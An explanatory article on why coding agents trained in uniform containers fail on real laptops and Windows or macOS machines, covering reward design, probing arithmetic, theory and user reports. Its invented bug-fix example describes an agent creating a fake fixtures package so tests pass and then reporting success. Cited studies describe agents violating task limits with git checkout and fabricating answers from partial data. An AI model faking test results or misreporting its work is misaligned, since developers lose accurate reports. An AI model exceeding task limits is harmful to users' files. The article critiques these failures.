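# Hardcoded environment conventions that break coding agents on unfamiliar machines

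## What a training container fixes and a real machine changes

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly issuing commands, making edits and reading the results. Developers use coding agents on their own computers or company servers to fix bugs, write features and run tests. Much of the agents' training takes place in containers, which are isolated, reproducible software environments that start from a stored image and usually run Linux. In a container prepared for training, the project is at a known path, its libraries are installed and its tests run. On a developer's laptop, a Windows machine or a build server, any of these conditions may not hold.

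An environment convention is a fact about the machine, such as a path, a shell or an installed test runner, that held throughout training and that the agent relies on without checking. After enough practice in one kind of container, a model tends to write the command that worked there. These conventions are learned habits, so "hardcoded" is a loose word for them.

### The loop and the reward

A language model only produces text. A program called the harness, sometimes called a scaffold, gives it instructions and tools, runs its commands and returns the output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model answers either with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, such as a request to run `ls`.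 After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

Everything the agent learns about the machine reaches it as text through this loop. Codex provides some of this automatically, inserting one message about file permissions and network access and another with the current working directory and the user's shell. In Bolin's example, these are a folder under `/Users` and zsh, the usual shell on a Mac. Neither message includes the Python version or the test command, so the agent has to either assume them or run a probe, a command used only to learn about the machine.

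A coding model practices its assumptions about the environment during reinforcement learning. It attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number, and training makes the output of the better attempts more likely. In coding, the number usually comes from tests. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds each task from a problem statement, a repository in a prepared environment, and a verifier, which is a program that returns 1 or 0 after the agent has finished. In a common form of the rule, given in the scoring prompt in *SWE-World* (2026), the reward is 1 if every "fail-to-pass" test (which failed before the fix) passes and every "pass-to-pass" test (which already passed) still does, and 0 otherwise.

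The training program then compares attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Du and colleagues use groups of eight. When four of the eight pass, each success has an advantage of about +1 and each failure about −1, and the update pushes the model toward the first and away from the second. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task teaches nothing.

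The reward is a single number for the whole attempt. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 bug-fixing tasks, and training was stable but the model did not learn. One reason Verma lists is that it was impossible to tell from the final reward which of roughly ten turns had mattered. So if a successful attempt starts with an unchecked assumption about the machine, the assumption is rewarded along with the fix.

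### Inside one task container

Verma's tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real issues from 12 popular Python projects. The agent receives a project as it was just before its developers fixed the issue, and its work is checked with the tests from after that fix. Epoch AI, a research organization that republished nearly all of the benchmark's images, examined the image for task 13371 from Django, a framework for building websites. That image has the three layers listed in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*: a base image, an environment image and an instance image.

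The base layer is Ubuntu Linux 22.04 for x86-64 processors, with Miniconda, which manages Python installations, in `/opt/miniconda3`. The environment layer creates a Python 3.6 environment called `testbed`, installs Django's dependencies into it and adds a line to the startup file of bash, the standard Linux shell, so that bash activates the environment automatically. The instance layer copies Django into `/testbed`, makes the files accessible to every user, resets the code to the commit before the fix and removes the link to the original repository. Finally, it installs Django in "editable" mode, so changes to the source take effect without reinstallation.

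All these setup scripts run in bash as root, the Linux administrator account. A configuration file holds the test command for each version of each project. For matplotlib, a plotting library, the command is pytest, a program that finds and runs Python tests. For older matplotlib versions, the same file sets the tests to run under an ordinary account instead of root.

An agent that starts work in a training container has nothing to set up. According to the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, the model explores `/testbed` with bash commands, edits the source files and submits its changes by printing a fixed marker. The harness then applies the changes and runs the tests to grade them. SWE-bench's (2024) evaluation program cleans up the containers afterwards. The training recipe in PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL* grades the changes in a fresh container, so leftovers from the agent's session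 cannot affect the score.

Training containers are deleted after use, a convention that is easy to overlook because no command depends on it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents on system tasks ran `git checkout` or installed dependencies, in violation of the task's limits, in up to 53% of cases. This does no lasting harm in a container that is deleted an hour later. On a laptop, `git checkout` can discard the owner's uncommitted work, and an installed library remains and can cause problems for the next project.

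Training environments are set up much like SWE-bench. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning for software agents typically relies on one container per task. The pipeline behind *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large open model, analyzes how a repository installs, uses that analysis to build a working environment, and generates the test commands. In *CodeMidas* (2026), every project starts from the same base image, and an agent installs the dependencies in advance. Each task is then run in six fresh containers, and must fail in two runs on the starting code and pass in four with the reference solution.

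This kind of screening removes broken machines because a score of zero caused by a crashed server would teach the model something false. Du and colleagues began with 36,884 candidate tasks. Rules on validity, diversity and complexity cut these to 22,806, checks that the task could run and be graded left 21,681, and a difficulty filter later reduced the pool to 2,699. During training they also excluded attempts that ended in timeouts or environment-setup failures, which made up between 2.4% and 7.1% of the total depending on the harness. As a result, the model learns nothing from machines where setup failed.

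Example data can go through a similar cleaning. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping, before reinforcement learning, only coding sessions that run in reproducible environments, then deleting "erroneous, redundant, or speculative operations" from them. The report leaves open whether a version check that turned out not to matter counts as redundant, but such a check would be a likely candidate for deletion.

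Commercial laboratories disclose less about their containers, but OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) introduced the company's first model trained to operate in Windows environments. Its earlier coding models had reached Windows users without that training.

### Six conventions, and how each one fails

A wrong assumption about the machine can fail loudly, with an immediate error that the agent can read and respond to, or silently, with a plausible but wrong result that the agent doesn't notice. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) reports both kinds of failure in tests on business-management software. Bad imports and wrong field names raised exceptions, but poor business decisions and policy breaches did not, and the agent almost always reported success. The study suggests that training on code contributes to this, because a program that runs has so often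 also completed the task.

The table lists six conventions. CI (continuous integration) servers, in the third column, automatically build and test every proposed change, often on several operating systems and language versions.

| Convention | What training fixes | What a workstation or CI server may have | Loud or silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| File layout and paths | Project in `/testbed`, one copy, every file writable | A folder in someone's home directory, a drive letter, a temporary CI folder, several copies of the project | Loud if the path is missing; silent if it leads to another copy |
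| Shell and operating system | bash on Ubuntu Linux | zsh on macOS, PowerShell on Windows, a smaller Linux without bash | Mostly loud; silent where a familiar command name does something different |
| Test runner | Installed, with a command known to work | Another runner, a project-specific script, tests that need a database | Loud if it is absent; silent if it runs and finds too few tests |
| Language version | One version per task, active from the start | Several versions side by side, or none under the expected name | Loud for missing features; silent where the same code gives another answer |
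| Network access or its absence | Often closed, with all packages already in the image | Open internet, a company proxy, a private package server, or a sandbox with no network | Loud for refused connections; silent if a test reaches a live service or an installer fetches a different package of the same name |
| Tool output format | One harness, with the same tool names and layout of results | Other tool names, shortened output, error messages in another language | Loud if the harness rejects a call; silent if shortened output looks complete |

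Real machines vary widely in the ways the third column lists. In a 2023 survey of Python developers, summarized by the programmer Simon Willison, 55% used Linux, 55% Windows and 29% macOS (respondents could pick several). Only 52% used pytest, and 25% used unittest, the runner that comes with Python. Before Python 3.12, unittest printed "OK" even when it found no tests, so a run that tested nothing looked like a success. Even inside the container, the dependency list for the Django task has a line that applies only on Windows, which the installer skips on Linux.

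Python versions vary just as much. In a survey published by JetBrains (2025), a maker of programming tools, 35% of Python users were on version 3.12, 21% on 3.11 and 15% on 3.13. *PEP 394*, a guideline for Unix-like systems, warns that the `python` command may be missing, or may start Python 2 or Python 3 (Staley, Coghlan and colleagues, 2011). A missing command causes an error, but if `python` starts Python 2, `3/2` gives 1 instead of Python 3's 1.5, and no error appears.

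People carry conventions from machine to machine too. Epoch AI's engineer wanted pip, the Python package installer, to stop storing downloaded files in the images, so he used the setting that current documentation recommends, `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR=1`. This worked on the images he tried first, but pip crashed on others because their old Python versions came with a pip older than version 19, where the value that turns the cache off is 0. Finding this out took him most of a day, even with an error message to start from.

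On the network row, an agent can be wrong by expecting a connection or by expecting none. Verma's containers had no network at all, and Du and colleagues restricted theirs and packed the test dependencies into the image. Real installations can also have the network closed by default. OpenAI's announcement describes Codex as running by default in a sandbox, a set of limits on what its commands may read, write or reach, with network access off and writes confined to the project folder.

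Tool format also changes when an agent moves, even though it belongs to the harness and seems the least tied to the computer of the six. The LongCat team merged search, file access, editing and shell commands into one standard interface for training, but a user's harness may offer none of those tools under the same names. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the component that reads the model's tool calls did not match the format the model used.

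### One bug fix on two machines

The following example, including its commands, is invented. A small Python project, `billing`, has a function `parse_amount` that reads the text "1,200" as the number 1. A one-line fix removes the comma before the conversion. The function's twelve tests load sample invoices from a second package, `acme-fixtures`, which the company keeps on its own package server.

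In the container, the harness runs each command as a separate process, as the deliberately simple harness mini-SWE-agent does. A directory change does not carry over to the next command, so each command starts with its own `cd`.

1. `cd /testbed && git status` reports no uncommitted changes.
2. `cd /testbed && grep -rn "def parse_amount" .` finds the function in `billing/money.py`.
3. `cd /testbed && python -m pytest tests/test_money.py` gives one failure and eleven passes.
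4. An edit to `money.py` removes the comma.
5. The test command from step 3 now gives twelve passes.

The agent submits its change, the verifier returns 1, and the harness deletes the container. The image already contained `acme-fixtures`, so nothing in the session showed where that package comes from.

The laptop belongs to a developer called Mara. It also runs Ubuntu and bash, so the example involves no differences in shell or operating system. She copied the project to `/home/mara/work/billing` this morning and has not yet run its tests. Her harness starts each command in that folder.

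1. `cd /testbed && git status` fails: "No such file or directory". The failure is loud and cheap. One probe, `pwd`, prints the real location, and a harness that states the working directory at the outset, as Codex does, might have spared the agent even that.
2. `grep -rn "def parse_amount" .` finds the function, as before.
3. `python -m pytest tests/test_money.py` fails: "python: command not found".
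4. `python3 -m pytest tests/test_money.py` gets further and fails: "No module named pytest".
5. `python3 -m venv .venv` creates a separate Python environment inside the project, which is the ordinary remedy.
6. `.venv/bin/pip install -r requirements-test.txt` fails: "No matching distribution found for acme-fixtures". This error is loud and also misleading. It reads as though the name or version were wrong, when in fact pip searched the public package index and the package exists only on the company's server.
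7. `.venv/bin/pip install pytest` succeeds.
8. `.venv/bin/python -m pytest tests/test_money.py` fails: "No module named 'acme_fixtures'".

The agent makes the same correct one-line edit as in the container. But suppose it then writes a small file called `acme_fixtures.py` with a few invented invoices and runs the tests again. Twelve pass, and the agent reports that all tests pass. The count is accurate, but it is little evidence that the project works, because the invoices are made up. Worse, the file stays in the folder, so even after Mara installs the real package, Python will import the invented one without showing an error. It would be better for the agent to report that it made the edit but could not run the tests, because they need a package from a server it cannot reach.

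### False belief, missing skill, impossible task

Each obstacle on Mara's laptop appeared as a failed command, and a benchmark would score any of them as zero, even though they need different fixes.

Commands that used `/testbed` and `python` relied on false assumptions about the machine. A sentence of information removes this kind of error. If the prompt gives the path and the name of the Python command, an otherwise competent agent has no reason to get either wrong.

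By step 4 the agent knew there was no pytest. It then needed the skill to build a working environment, which a better description of the laptop would not have given it. Installing dependencies is hard enough to have its own benchmarks. *EnvAgent* (2026), which automates building such environments, notes that most code agents rely on an environment that already runs.

It is hard to tell from a score whether an agent failed because of a mistaken belief or a missing skill. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers gave two agents the data and code of published studies and had them rerun the analyses. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, repaired compatibility and environment problems without being told to. Codex did so inconsistently, and with the same prompt it averaged 47.2% accuracy over three runs. Codex may have lacked the skill, or had it and not used it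 unprompted. The natural test is to explicitly instruct the agent to repair the environment, because an instruction can get an agent to use a skill it already has but is unlikely to give it a new one. The researchers did write a second version of the prompt.

The private server was a third kind of obstacle. Nobody, however skilled or well informed, could have run those tests on that laptop without credentials, so the only good result was an accurate report. Training offers little practice at writing such a report. *CodeMidas* discards any task whose reference solution does not pass every time, and a verifier that checks only the final state of the code gives an honest "I could not test this" the same score as a false claim of success.

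Impossible tasks also distort measurement. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because a fault in the task setup let only 60 of 172 attempts reach the verifier. Without that detail, the drop could be mistaken for a loss of programming ability. A low score on an unfamiliar machine should count against an agent only if someone has shown that a correct solution would have passed there.

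## Theory: why training on one kind of machine produces unchecked assumptions

On Mara's laptop, the agent could have corrected its false belief about the project's location by running `pwd`, which would have taken one step. Whether that step is worth taking depends on how often the agent's assumptions are wrong and how much harm a wrong one does.

### When a probe pays

Suppose a probe costs c steps, the machine differs from the agent's assumption with probability m, and a mismatch that the agent has not detected beforehand costs L steps. An agent that always probes pays c. An agent that never probes pays mL on average. So probing pays when

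mL > c, or equivalently m > c/L.

With c = 1 and L = 8, the threshold is m = 12.5%. If one machine in five is different (m = 20%), an agent that skips the probe loses 1.6 steps on average. Probing takes one step, so it saves 0.6 steps on average. If m = 0, every probe wastes a step.

These numbers are illustrative, and the inequality assumes that the probe saves all the steps a mismatch would add, which it often won't. An agent that finds out early that pytest is missing still has to install it. If that takes three steps, the probe saves only five of the eight, the threshold rises to 20%, and the gain at m = 20% disappears. However, one command can check several conventions at once. If six conventions each fail on 3% of machines and each failure adds eight steps, none of them justifies its own probe, but a single command that covers all six takes one step and saves 1.44 on average.

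Training containers keep m close to zero by design. *CodeMidas* retains the test data and build scripts that a finished solution will need, and Du and colleagues pin the versions of dependencies for tasks without a prebuilt image. A probe then uses a step without improving the result, so training selects against it, how strongly depending on the scoring rule. If attempts have a tight step limit, or if the reward shrinks with length, a wasted command lowers the score directly. If the reward depends only on the tests and the step limit is loose, the extra command does not change the score, so no update favors keeping it.

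The result is different for a loud failure. If L = 2, with one step for the failed command and one for the correction, trying first and reading the error is the better policy until m exceeds 50%. The failed `cd /testbed` on Mara's laptop was a loud failure that served as a probe.

L can be much larger when a failure is silent. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that run in containers. In one run, a `cd` into the repository failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error appeared at step 23, when git reported that the folder was not a repository. Counting only those 21 steps as the loss, a one-step `pwd` would save steps on average at any m above about 5%.

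An agent that followed the inequality would probe more on unfamiliar machines and less on familiar ones. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether models adjust this way. Its agent had to read a data file without knowing the separator, the quotation mark or how many header rows to skip. The filename was a clue, and the most likely option for each of these was right about 67% of the time. The agent could check the format first or run its code straight away, and each action reduced the final reward by a factor that varied between tasks. After reinforcement learning, an 8-billion-parameter model always checked the format before first running its code, even when running code reduced the reward only a little. The model had done the same before this training, so the training neither created the fixed routine nor replaced it with a decision rule.

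Telling the model the odds helped. In a simpler task with three boxes and one prize, the share of runs that matched the optimal policy rose from 23% to 94% when the prompt stated each box's probability. In the file task, the model began to adapt to the costs, although the reward after training rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. These results come from one small model on artificial tasks, but they suggest that a model can do this arithmetic once it has a figure for m, and that training on reward alone may leave it with a routine. In a container where checks never improve the reward, the model will likely learn to skip them.

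### Epistemic POMDPs

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent sees the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the state contains everything it needs to choose well. If part of the state is hidden, the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, showed that an agent trained on a limited set of environments faces a hidden variable after training, even if every environment is fully observable, because it does not know which environment it is in. They call this an epistemic POMDP because the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

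The construction goes as follows. The training data D leave many environments possible, and P(M | D) is the probability of environment M given those data. Each episode draws one M from this distribution and keeps it until the end. The agent sees the state within M but not the identity of M. If J_M(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π in environment M, its value in the epistemic POMDP is

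J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D).

If the beliefs before training were sound, a policy's expected reward in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected reward at deployment. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best one to deploy. In general, that policy depends on the history of the episode, since earlier observations carry information about M. AIhub's *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (2021), a plain-language account of the work, lists information-gathering actions among the ways an agent can handle this uncertainty. However, Arumugam and Singh describe exact solutions to this family of problems as intractable.

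Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to rely on the map. In new zoos, looking through the windows is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of the maps. For a coding agent, running `cd /testbed` is like following the map, and running `pwd` is like looking through the windows.

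Two of their proofs apply to conventions. The first concerns a policy that is optimal in nearly all environments. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in most environments and loses k in a fraction ε of them. Always taking it yields 1 − (k + 1)ε on average, which is negative once k exceeds 1/ε − 1. Tossing a coin between that action and doing nothing then loses only half as much. With ε = 1%, a habit that is right in 99% of environments does worse than chance if the loss exceeds 99. An unchecked `git checkout` fits this pattern, since it is harmless in a container but not on a laptop.

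The other proof shows that the best policy may consist of actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment. In the example, one action earns a reward of 1 in environment A and −2 in environment B, and another action does the reverse. If A and B are equally likely and the agent has no memory, doing nothing is best, although an agent that knew its environment would never choose it. A probe such as `uname`, the command that prints the operating system, has the same property, because an agent that already knew whether it was on Ubuntu or a Mac would skip it. Training that optimizes behavior as if the machine were known will therefore not produce the probe.

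An agent doesn't need to find out which environment it is in if one policy is optimal in all of them. For example, running `git status` in the folder where the harness starts the agent works whether that folder is `/testbed` or `/home/mara/work/billing`. An agent can therefore sometimes drop an assumption instead of checking it.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It lost a point for each wrong answer and could keep guessing. On new pictures, the standard agent either got it right immediately or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. A variant that ruled out labels it had already tried did no better in training but did better on new pictures. Language-model agents are less limited because their prompt contains the history of the session, and they have learned from text that Windows exists. The theory explains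 why training on one kind of container doesn't reward a model for using that knowledge. It doesn't predict how much of the knowledge survives training, or how often an agent will use it anyway. Varying the machines during training, known as domain randomization, would raise m and let probes earn reward.

### Three explanations of the same behavior

An agent might type a Linux command into PowerShell for at least three reasons, which lead to different predictions. It may have picked up the habit while training in containers. It may have learned it in pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text, where Unix commands are common. Or its harness may never have given it the name of the operating system.

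| Explanation | Prediction | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Habits reinforced in containers | Mistakes match details of the training images, such as `/testbed`, and become more frequent with container training | The same model before and after that training, with the same harness and unfamiliar machine |
| Unix-heavy pretraining text | Mistakes are present before any agent training and follow what is common in public text | The same pair, where the error rate should barely change |
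| A harness that leaves the machine undescribed | Most mistakes disappear once the prompt gives the system, shell and path | The same model and machine, with and without the description |

The evidence on pretraining is indirect. *Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that public PowerShell code is scarce compared with Java or Python. In *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation* (2024), most models did well on single-line Bash commands without being given examples. However, web text may teach less Bash than this result suggests, since *BashCoder-R1* (2026) describes control words such as `case`, `until` and `trap` as rare in general pretraining data. Pretraining plausibly explains why agents default to `ls` and `grep`, but it probably doesn't explain why they expect a `/testbed` directory, unless the pretraining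 text includes published agent sessions.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found signs of both training and pretraining effects. They placed complete solutions in the agents' environments and measured how often the agents used them. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, they compared two versions of one model. The version fine-tuned on AppWorld solved 44.2% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for the version fine-tuned on broader terminal tasks. But it used the planted solution in only 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3%. As the container explanation would suggest, narrower training improved performance on familiar tasks but made the model less likely to act on unexpected information.

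In another of their tests, adding a file-editing tool made a model less likely to use solutions it had come across, even though its fine-tuning had never included that tool. Engländer and colleagues infer that the pattern comes from pretraining. This inference is weakly supported, because they started from a finished reasoning model whose training might have included similar tools. A planted solution is also an unusual kind of surprise, and a model may avoid it because using it looks like cheating.

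Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *OS-Bench* that most benchmarks and tool interfaces for software agents are still centered on Linux. Native Windows differs in how its shells interpret commands, how paths and special characters work, and how it manages files and processes. If the harness doesn't describe the machine, that explains why the agent starts without the right belief, but not why it fails to run `uname`. Even if adding a description fixed the mistakes, that wouldn't show whether the false default came from containers or pretraining, because new information can override a habit learned from either.

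Two existing models come close to providing the right before-and-after comparison. *Dockerless* (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a 9-billion-parameter model, changing only the example sessions. One copy learned from sessions in an environment prepared for each repository, and the other from sessions without one. They scored 60.0% and 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. Because the benchmark provides prepared containers, these near-equal scores are little evidence of the models' habits, but running the same two copies on unprepared machines could reveal them. If both sets of sessions used a Linux shell, that experiment would test reliance on installed dependencies but not reliance on bash.

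### What error messages can correct

Unchecked assumptions often matter little when they fail loudly, because a capable model can try the familiar command, read the error and adapt. The arithmetic for L = 2 supports this. Among the 610 successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71% included at least one error from which the agent recovered. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found that agents on web and desktop tasks resolved 725 of 1,403 errors without help, often within a few steps, and that an earlier recovery could help with later errors of the same type. Agents can also be trained to recover. *ReTerm* (2026) trained a terminal agent on the states left by its own failed sessions and reports gains that carried over to other tasks and harnesses.

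But an error message only helps if the agent interprets it correctly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that an agent often answered an error with an apology, because the message did not include a way to recover. In one of Zhao and colleagues' cases, the shell printed "sudo: not found", which means only that `sudo`, the program for running commands as administrator, is not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and set up the shared folder in the wrong place, though with all the access rules correct. Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one in time in 92% of the successes and 37% of the failures.

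Unverified assumptions about the task or the environment were the largest single cause of decisive errors in that study, accounting for 30.7% of them. Assumptions about the machine alone must account for a smaller share. The study also used models from 2025, and newer ones may read errors better.

Reading error messages more carefully doesn't help when a tool fails without reporting an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into the tools of six models. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a list with an item missing, they did so in 58.8% of trials, compared with 26.8% when the call had succeeded. Reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. Instructing the models to check every result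 made no measurable difference in a test on one pair of models.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar divide using a real file system and shell. When the system denied permission, agents reported the failure in 78.1% of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. One agent received half of a table, added it up, and gave total revenue as $32,000 instead of $48,750. Of the four models, the one that recovered best still fabricated answers in 27.2% of its partial-data runs. A test runner that finds only half the tests and prints "OK" puts a coding agent in the same position, although neither study tested that case.

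Noticing such a fault requires outside evidence. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) used simple consistency rules, such as that the records matching a condition and those not matching it must add up to the total. Letting agents answer "cannot be determined" after a warning based on such a rule cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, but letting them do so without that evidence had no effect. In production, the evidence can take a long time to appear. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined eight weeks of incidents in one running agent system and found the longest-hidden failures at the boundaries between parts, including the boundary between the development and target operating systems.

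Suppose a mismatch adds 2 steps if the agent notices it and 20 if it does not. With Kraishan's detection rates, L, the average number of steps lost to a mismatch, is about 3.6 for a loud failure and 9.4 for a silent one. By the inequality, a one-step probe then saves steps on average when m is above 28% for loud failures and above 11% for silent ones.

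## User reports of Linux commands on Windows and macOS

Most mismatches between Linux, Windows and macOS cause visible errors. An agent that sends a bash command to PowerShell usually gets an error message within a second and should lose only a step or two. Users still complain about these failures because some agents correct the command, then repeat the mistake a few minutes later.

### Same command, different result

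Windows comes with two shells, Cmd (Command Prompt) and Windows PowerShell 5.1. PowerShell 7 and Git Bash, a version of bash included with Git for Windows, must be installed separately. macOS has Unix shells, but many of its standard commands come from BSD, a family of Unix systems, and take different options from the GNU versions on most Linux machines.

| Difference | Command | Result | Loud or silent |
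|---|---|---|---|
| Command chaining | `cd api && npm test` | Works in bash, Cmd and PowerShell 7. PowerShell 5.1 rejects `&&` as "not a valid statement separator" | Loud |
| Path separators and drive letters | `cd C:\work\api` in Git Bash | Bash drops the backslashes, looks for `C:workapi` and finds no such folder | Loud |
| Quoting | `echo "\$HOME"` | Bash prints `$HOME`. PowerShell prints a backslash followed by the path of the home folder | Silent |
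| Line endings | `./build.sh` on Linux, after a Windows editor saved the file | Linux looks for an interpreter whose name ends in an invisible character, and fails | Loud |
| `sed -i` (edit a file in place) | `sed -i 's/old/new/g' file.txt` on a Mac | "invalid command code f" | Loud |
| `date` | `date -d 2024-01-15 +%s` on a Mac | A usage error. Linux prints the date as a number of seconds | Loud |
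| `python` and `python3` | `python app.py` on a recent Mac | "command not found", although `python3` may work | Loud |
| Upper and lower case in filenames | `echo x > Config.json` beside an existing `config.json` | Linux creates a second file. Windows and macOS, with their usual settings, overwrite the first | Silent |
| Homebrew, a package manager for Macs | `/usr/local/bin/brew --version` on an Apple-chip Mac | "no such file or directory", because Homebrew is normally in `/opt/homebrew` there | Loud |

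Two posts on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, propose that Cursor automatically replace `&&` with a semicolon, which PowerShell accepts (*Cursor AI Uses Incorrect Command Separator in Agent Mode on PowerShell* and *Bug Report*). This can do more harm than the original error, which is easy to read, because a semicolon runs the second command even if the first fails. In bash, `npm test && git push` publishes the code only if the tests pass, whereas `npm test; git push` publishes it even when they fail. In PowerShell 5.1, `npm test; if ($?) { git push }` keeps the original behavior, because `$?` records whether the last command succeeded.

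The `sed` error is harder to interpret. According to *Text Processing*, a guide to the BSD and GNU tools, BSD `sed` expects a backup extension after `-i`. It reads the edit as that extension and then tries to run the filename as a command, which produces the "f" in the error. The Mac form, `sed -i '' 's/old/new/g' file.txt`, fails on Linux. On a Mac, the common variant `sed -i -e 's/old/new/g' file.txt` makes the edit without an error but also leaves a backup called `file.txt-e`, which the agent may commit.

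Tools built for coding agents contain the same mistakes. LaplaceYoung (2026) fixed a workflow in the agent tool Archon that stopped on Macs at `sed -i`. The new version writes the edited text to a temporary file and renames it, which works on both Linux and macOS. 404prefrontalcortexnotfound (2026) found a fault in a script from GitHub's Spec Kit that updates agents' context files. The script inserts a line break in a way that works with GNU `sed` but fails silently with the BSD version.

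A macOS translation of a Linux command can look correct and still give a different result. skills.sh's *macOS*, an instruction file for agents, recommends `date -j -f '%Y-%m-%d' '2024-01-15' '+%s'` for converting a date to a Unix timestamp on a Mac. The command runs, but BSD `date` fills in the current time of day where GNU `date` uses midnight. If a script compares the two timestamps, they will differ on almost every run.

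Line-ending and filename problems can also occur without an error message. On Linux, `grep 'done$' log.txt` finds no lines ending in "done" if the file has Windows line endings, because each line has an invisible carriage return at the end. A web page that references `Logo.png` when the file is named `logo.png` works on a Mac but breaks on a Linux server, so the developer may first see the error in CI.

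Scripts can also hide the error caused by a missing command. marcusquinn (2026) describes an AI job on a Mac that ran about every 35 minutes and returned an empty response 17 times in a row. The job used `timeout`, a GNU command that the Mac's scheduler could not find. The script discarded the error messages and substituted an empty string for the AI's answer, so the log recorded only that the AI had produced no usable plan. The fix uses GNU `timeout` where it exists and a hand-written equivalent elsewhere.

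A missing Homebrew command often has a similar cause, which is that the shell's search path doesn't include Homebrew's folder. UT Austin course slides tell students to open a new terminal or run the `brew shellenv` command that the installer prints. Students should repeat the failing step on a department Linux machine before asking an agent to debug a laptop, because if the step works there, the fault is in the laptop's setup.

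### What users describe

In *Always tries Unix commands first*, a Windows user of a Cursor version built on December 22, 2024 asked for PowerShell commands both in a rules file and directly, but the agent kept trying Unix commands first and then apologizing. In the *Bug Report* post, rules and prompts specified the semicolon, but the agent went back to `&&` within a few interactions. Each failed command also used up the user's paid credits.

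A later Cursor report, *Agents ignore rule to use Powershell commands and default to Linux*, concerns a September 2025 version used with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The user had set a persistent rule to "always use PowerShell commands and syntax". Cursor replied that version 1.7, released on September 29, 2025, had fixed the problem by detecting the shell. Another user answered that the fix seemed to have broken Cursor for Windows users whose agent relied on bash inside WSL, the Linux system that runs within Windows.

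The problem continued after the fix. In January 2026, Wollack reported in *Powershell support in Cursor* that with Cursor 2.4.21 and Claude Opus 4.5, the agent's first command consistently failed because it was in bash syntax, as it had for months. Wollack couldn't tell whether the model had failed to use details of the environment supplied by the harness or had never received them. Cursor's representative suggested a rule as a stopgap and said the agent should detect the environment by itself.

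*Agent/Model Tries Using PowerShell Commands when Cmd is the Default Terminal*, from March 2026, reports the opposite mismatch, in which Cursor sent PowerShell syntax to Cmd. Cursor's staff confirmed that the cause was their shell detection, which defaulted to PowerShell on Windows regardless of the terminal the user had chosen. A model that wrote commands for the detected shell would still have sent the wrong ones.

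GitHub Copilot users report much the same. GitHub Community discussion 158885, *Copilot generates bash commands when I am using powershell on windows*, was online by July 2025 and begins with a `cd` and a `mkdir` joined by `&&`. One participant had written a detailed instruction to use only PowerShell, with a correct and an incorrect example, but Copilot still defaulted to Linux commands. It complied only when the same text was in a file inside the repository, so the model may never have received the first copy. Another participant made Git Bash the default terminal instead of PowerShell and turned off Copilot's terminal-selection tool, after which bash commands worked.

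Google Antigravity is another editor built around agents. In *The antigravity custom powershell causes the agent to make all sorts of errors*, a thread that was online by May 2026, one user says the agent runs bash commands in PowerShell, corrects them when they fail, and soon goes back to bash. Another user solved the problem by switching the terminal profile from "Windows PowerShell" to "PowerShell", and says that `tail`, `grep` and `sed` then worked. Neither version of PowerShell includes those three programs, so the fix probably depended on other software on that computer and may not work elsewhere.

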